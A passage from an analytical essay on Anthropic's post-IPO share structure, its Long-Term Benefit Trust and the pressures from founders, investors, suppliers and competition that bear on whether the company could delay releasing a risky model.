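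Most of the $7 billion that Anthropic raised in the year to May 2024 came from Amazon and Google, according to TIME. Amazon has since committed up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones. Augment cites a Fortune report that about half of both companies' recent AI profit gains came from marking up the value of their Anthropic stakes. They therefore have reason to care about Anthropic's valuation as well as about selling it computing power.

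Anthropic raised more money in May 2026. In the funding announcement, which the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026) also published, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital praised Claude's adoption by demanding organisations and "the enormous opportunity ahead". Investors rarely depart from predictable praise in press releases, so this is weak evidence of their motives, but it is consistent with wanting growth. Public shareholders joined these investors six months later.

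### What each share class can decide

The prospectus divides Anthropic's shares into five classes, three of which carry no right to profits.

| Class | Holders | Right to profits | What the holders decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic investors, including Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
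| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Who fills four of the seven board seats |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three board seats |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few specified matters |

The single Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them 1.6% of the total vote after the IPO, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted the same way, they would have about 61% of the general vote (50.1% + 7 × 1.6%), although they own only about 9% of the company.

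Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses some time after fewer than three founders remain. Lichtenberg says 90 days, and the L.A. Times says about three years. Once the share lapses, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so even a majority of shareholders would need several elections to replace the directors it can vote on.

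The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of Anthropic's structure designed to protect its mission. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company on the trust's original design, describe that design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. At first the trust elected one of five directors. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

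None of the four current trustees has a financial stake in Anthropic. They are Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat is empty. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, was once a trustee, and he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

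Originally, a large enough majority of shareholders could change or end the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew over time. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, calls this a kill switch. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told her that the kill switch made the arrangement workable, because trustees who might lose their positions would not push investors too far.

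Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter had in mind the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew a licence to sell the ice cream in Israel. They had the legal power to do so, but after boycotts and a fall in Unilever's share price, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights anyway. It later spun off its whole ice-cream business.

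According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust under the new structure. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders, so the power to override the trust seems to have passed from investors to insiders. This protects the trust from being overruled by outside shareholders, but not by the people it supervises.

### Who would win an argument about a delay

Suppose Anthropic has trained a profitable model but can't tell from its tests whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon.

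If the founders want to delay the release, they can do so even if public shareholders object. Shareholders can't elect a director whom the founders oppose, and a hostile buyer couldn't gain control by buying every Class A share that the founders don't own. Shareholders could still sell. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and reduce the value of employees' shares, so employees might object to the delay too.

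The trustees would find it much harder to delay a model that the founders wanted to release. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The trustees would have to persuade their four directors, or replace them with people who agreed. Those four could then outvote the other three and tell management to wait, or appoint a new chief executive.

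A 4–3 majority may be less secure than it looks. thezvi cautions that the rules for one of the trust's four seats are trickier than for the others. If the trust couldn't rely on that director, it would have only three of the seven votes. Before the IPO, some board decisions also required more than a simple majority, according to Gioino. Replacing directors also takes longer than releasing a model, which managers can do the same day.

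The founders could also ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Employees would then decide the outcome, as they did at OpenAI. Class E votes go almost entirely to employees who have pledged shares to charity, roughly in proportion to their pledges. These employees may care about the mission more than most, but they also want their donations to be worth a lot.

Outside shareholders could gain influence if the founders disagreed. If one founder left and the other six split 3–3 over the election of a director, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes. The founders hold about 22% of Class A, so other investors could decide who won the seat, though they still wouldn't vote on the model itself.

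Whoever runs the company is therefore most likely to prevail, because a release goes ahead unless someone stops it. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement that managers leave such a decision to the board. On paper OpenAI has a clearer safeguard, since the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But the company is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the committee that handles board nominations.

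### The promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and nobody is safer.

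In *Racing to the Precipice*, a dislike of losing is enough to make the leading team behave in much the same way, even without impatient shareholders.

The newsletter Transformer headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses". Critics object that a promise to pause is most valuable when several developers are equally advanced, because each is then most tempted to skip precautions, and that the new policy drops the promise in that situation. Anthropic could reply that a promise it would have broken under pressure was never worth much, but a written promise is embarrassing to break, which gives people inside the company an argument for keeping it.

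The procedure used for OpenAI yields no public evidence tying the change to an investor's demand. The timing is mildly suspicious. By December 2025, Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for an IPO, according to Business Standard, and it filed confidentially three months after changing the policy. A promise to stop work indefinitely would have been awkward to explain to prospective shareholders. Managers could have seen this without being told, in which case there would be no message from an investor to find.

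Competition explains the change at least as well, and it also explains why Anthropic linked its willingness to pause to the size of its lead. If the aim had been to please investors, the company could have dropped the promise altogether. I think rivalry was probably the main cause, and that investors' expectations made the decision easier. The trust didn't prevent the change, but its appointees weren't yet a majority of the board.

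### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth responded by sanctioning the company under two supply-chain laws, according to askhoma. Reuters reported in March 2026, citing unnamed sources, that some investors were urging Anthropic to calm the dispute.

That would be direct evidence of pressure, though not necessarily pressure to give up the restrictions, since an investor could want politer language and the same contract terms. Anthropic went to court, and on 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

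The company risked substantial revenue to restrict how customers could use its product, and its investors either couldn't stop it or didn't try very hard. They had more formal power then than now, because the Class F share did not yet exist. The dispute didn't deter new investment, since the May funding round came only a few months after the sanctions.

The dispute provides less evidence about delays. When Anthropic refuses one customer's terms, it loses that customer's business and perhaps some others', but if it held back a new model, it could lose its place at the frontier. The refusal may also have pleased employees and customers who disliked the military's demands, which would have offset some of the loss.

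### Mission and pace in the prospectus

Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also said that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. These warnings don't commit Anthropic to cautious decisions, but they make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that such a decision came as a surprise.

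Anthropic's statements about competition suggest the opposite. As thezvi reads it, the company's business plan centres on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. But CBS News reports that the company also acknowledges new models could then arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

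The prospectus makes no unilateral promise on pacing beyond the promise to admit outside evaluators that accompanied Amodei's September essay. Anything more depends on the whole industry. thezvi concludes that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A lawyer drafting a prospectus would want to play down both, so the document may understate what the founders would give up.

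On the first day of trading, Amodei pledged not to bend to business pressure. Shareholders have almost no means of making him break this pledge, but competition could. If OpenAI releases a better model and customers start to leave, Amodei could rush out a replacement without any shareholder asking for it. He could honestly say that he did so for the mission, because a company that believes it must stay at the frontier to do any good has a reason to hurry whatever its owners want.

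### Bills that have to be paid

The L.A. Times puts Anthropic's non-cancellable deals for computing power at roughly $500 billion, including $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI subsidiary, $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, counted about $450 billion of cloud agreements over seven to ten years. thezvi's own total is the $800 billion mentioned earlier. The totals differ because they count different contracts.

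Spread evenly over ten years, these commitments come to between $45 billion and $80 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. The high end of the range exceeds that rate, so Anthropic has in effect committed to its suppliers that it will grow.

Fixed costs make it expensive to delay a model. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion. If holding back a model had reduced that quarter's revenue by 10%, or $1.7 billion, while costs stayed the same, over 90% of that profit would have disappeared.

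Anthropic could easily survive such a pause in 2026. Its cash reserves at the end of June and the proceeds of the IPO total about $225 billion before fees, and the lost $1.7 billion is less than 1% of that. Even if revenue halved and costs stayed at their third-quarter level, the company could cover the resulting loss of about $26 billion a year for more than eight years. But much of the computing power hasn't been delivered yet, and the bills will rise when it is. Anthropic might not be able to afford a similar pause in 2029, after a year of disappointing sales.

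Anthropic could also use the computers to run existing models for customers, or to test a delayed model more thoroughly, instead of training new ones. It may be able to leave some contracts early, too. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the filing, describes a clause that let either side end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. If the clause is still in force, Anthropic can escape one of its largest bills, but SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, can also cut off Anthropic's access to the computers.

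Lenders also have a claim on Anthropic. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt yields around 8.5%, according to thezvi. Bondholders have no votes. As in the earlier example, they would generally prefer the company to be careful with its money, but its owners would be tempted to gamble on a quick release if Anthropic were close to missing a payment.

Amazon and Google therefore have more influence over Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders. They can't vote against a delay, but Anthropic will need to negotiate with them again, and they would sell less computing power to a developer that slowed down for long. Using several suppliers makes Anthropic less dependent on each one, whereas OpenAI depended far more heavily on Microsoft in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, considers pressure from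 such parties as well as from traditional shareholders, and suggests that the structures of both OpenAI and Anthropic may not be well equipped to ensure safety.

### Founders in control elsewhere

If investors were the main source of aggression, developers whose founders can ignore investors should be more cautious. The December 2025 AI Safety Index allows a rough check of this prediction.

| Developer | Who controls the votes | Main source of money | Grade |
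|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its seven founders, since the IPO | Outside investors and sales | C+ |
| OpenAI | A foundation, which appoints the directors | Outside investors and sales | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through Alphabet | Alphabet's advertising | C |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Advertising | D |
| xAI | Elon Musk, now through SpaceX | Outside investors and SpaceX | D |
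| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | His hedge fund, High-Flyer | D |

Founder control doesn't guarantee a good grade. Anthropic earned its C+ before the Class F share existed, when its investors could still have ended the trust. Six companies are too few to show that founder control makes developers worse, and the grades depend partly on publishing documents, which a founder who answers to nobody has less reason to do.

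At Meta, founder control has protected the company from shareholders who wanted more caution. Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). For years Meta resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reports. Those activists may not have spoken for most investors, but a company without a controlling founder would have had more reason to listen to them.

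Page and Brin no longer run Alphabet, so their votes mostly protect the managers they trust. Google went public in 2004 under its founders' control, with the motto "Don't be evil". By 2011, according to the L.A. Times, the Federal Trade Commission had accused it of deceiving users about their privacy. A second case followed a year later, and Google settled both without admitting wrongdoing. Few investors had the power to demand those practices, but the managers may still have adopted them to raise advertising revenue.

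SpaceX concentrates power in one person, whereas Anthropic's founders have to persuade one another, since four of the seven would have to support any use of the Class F share. This could be an advantage for Anthropic, but it would help less if the founders all shared the same mistaken belief. They have worked together for years and left OpenAI together, so their judgements are probably far from independent.

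DeepSeek comes closest to a developer without outside investors. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that Liang co-founded, paid for its development, so it had no venture funds to satisfy while it built the models that made it famous. It still got a D, and it publishes its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so it can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. But DeepSeek operates under different laws from American developers and has less access to advanced chips, so its grade is weak evidence of what an American developer would do without investors.

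Research on founder control in other industries mostly concerns returns. Lichtenberg reports Jay Ritter's finding that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in the three years after their IPOs, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may arise because founders can insist on extra votes when their companies look unusually promising. Adams (2026), in *The Governance of Dual Class Firms*, judges the evidence on the value of dual-class shares inconclusive and suggests that researchers pay more attention to founders' visions.

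Founder control replaces the investors' appetite for risk with the founder's. In the earlier example, diversified shareholders preferred the aggressive plan once its chance of success exceeded 18.5%, while an undiversified founder needed 36.9%. If everyone put the chance at 30%, founder control would produce the cautious choice. If the founder instead put it at 40%, both would prefer the aggressive plan, and founder control would change nothing. But if investors put it at only 15%, founder control would let the founder choose the aggressive plan against their wishes.

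Anthropic's founders differ from the founder in that example because they have some money outside the company and have promised to give most of their wealth away. Each sold about $280 million of shares in the IPO and kept roughly $23 billion worth at the first day's closing price, of which they have pledged 80%. The pledge reduces their personal gain from success but may not make them more careful. A charity can do nearly as much good with its second billion dollars as with its first, whereas a second billion adds very little to a person's comfort. Founders who think of their shares mainly as future donations could therefore be almost as willing to gamble as a diversified shareholder, unless they also count the harm that a failed gamble would do to everyone else.
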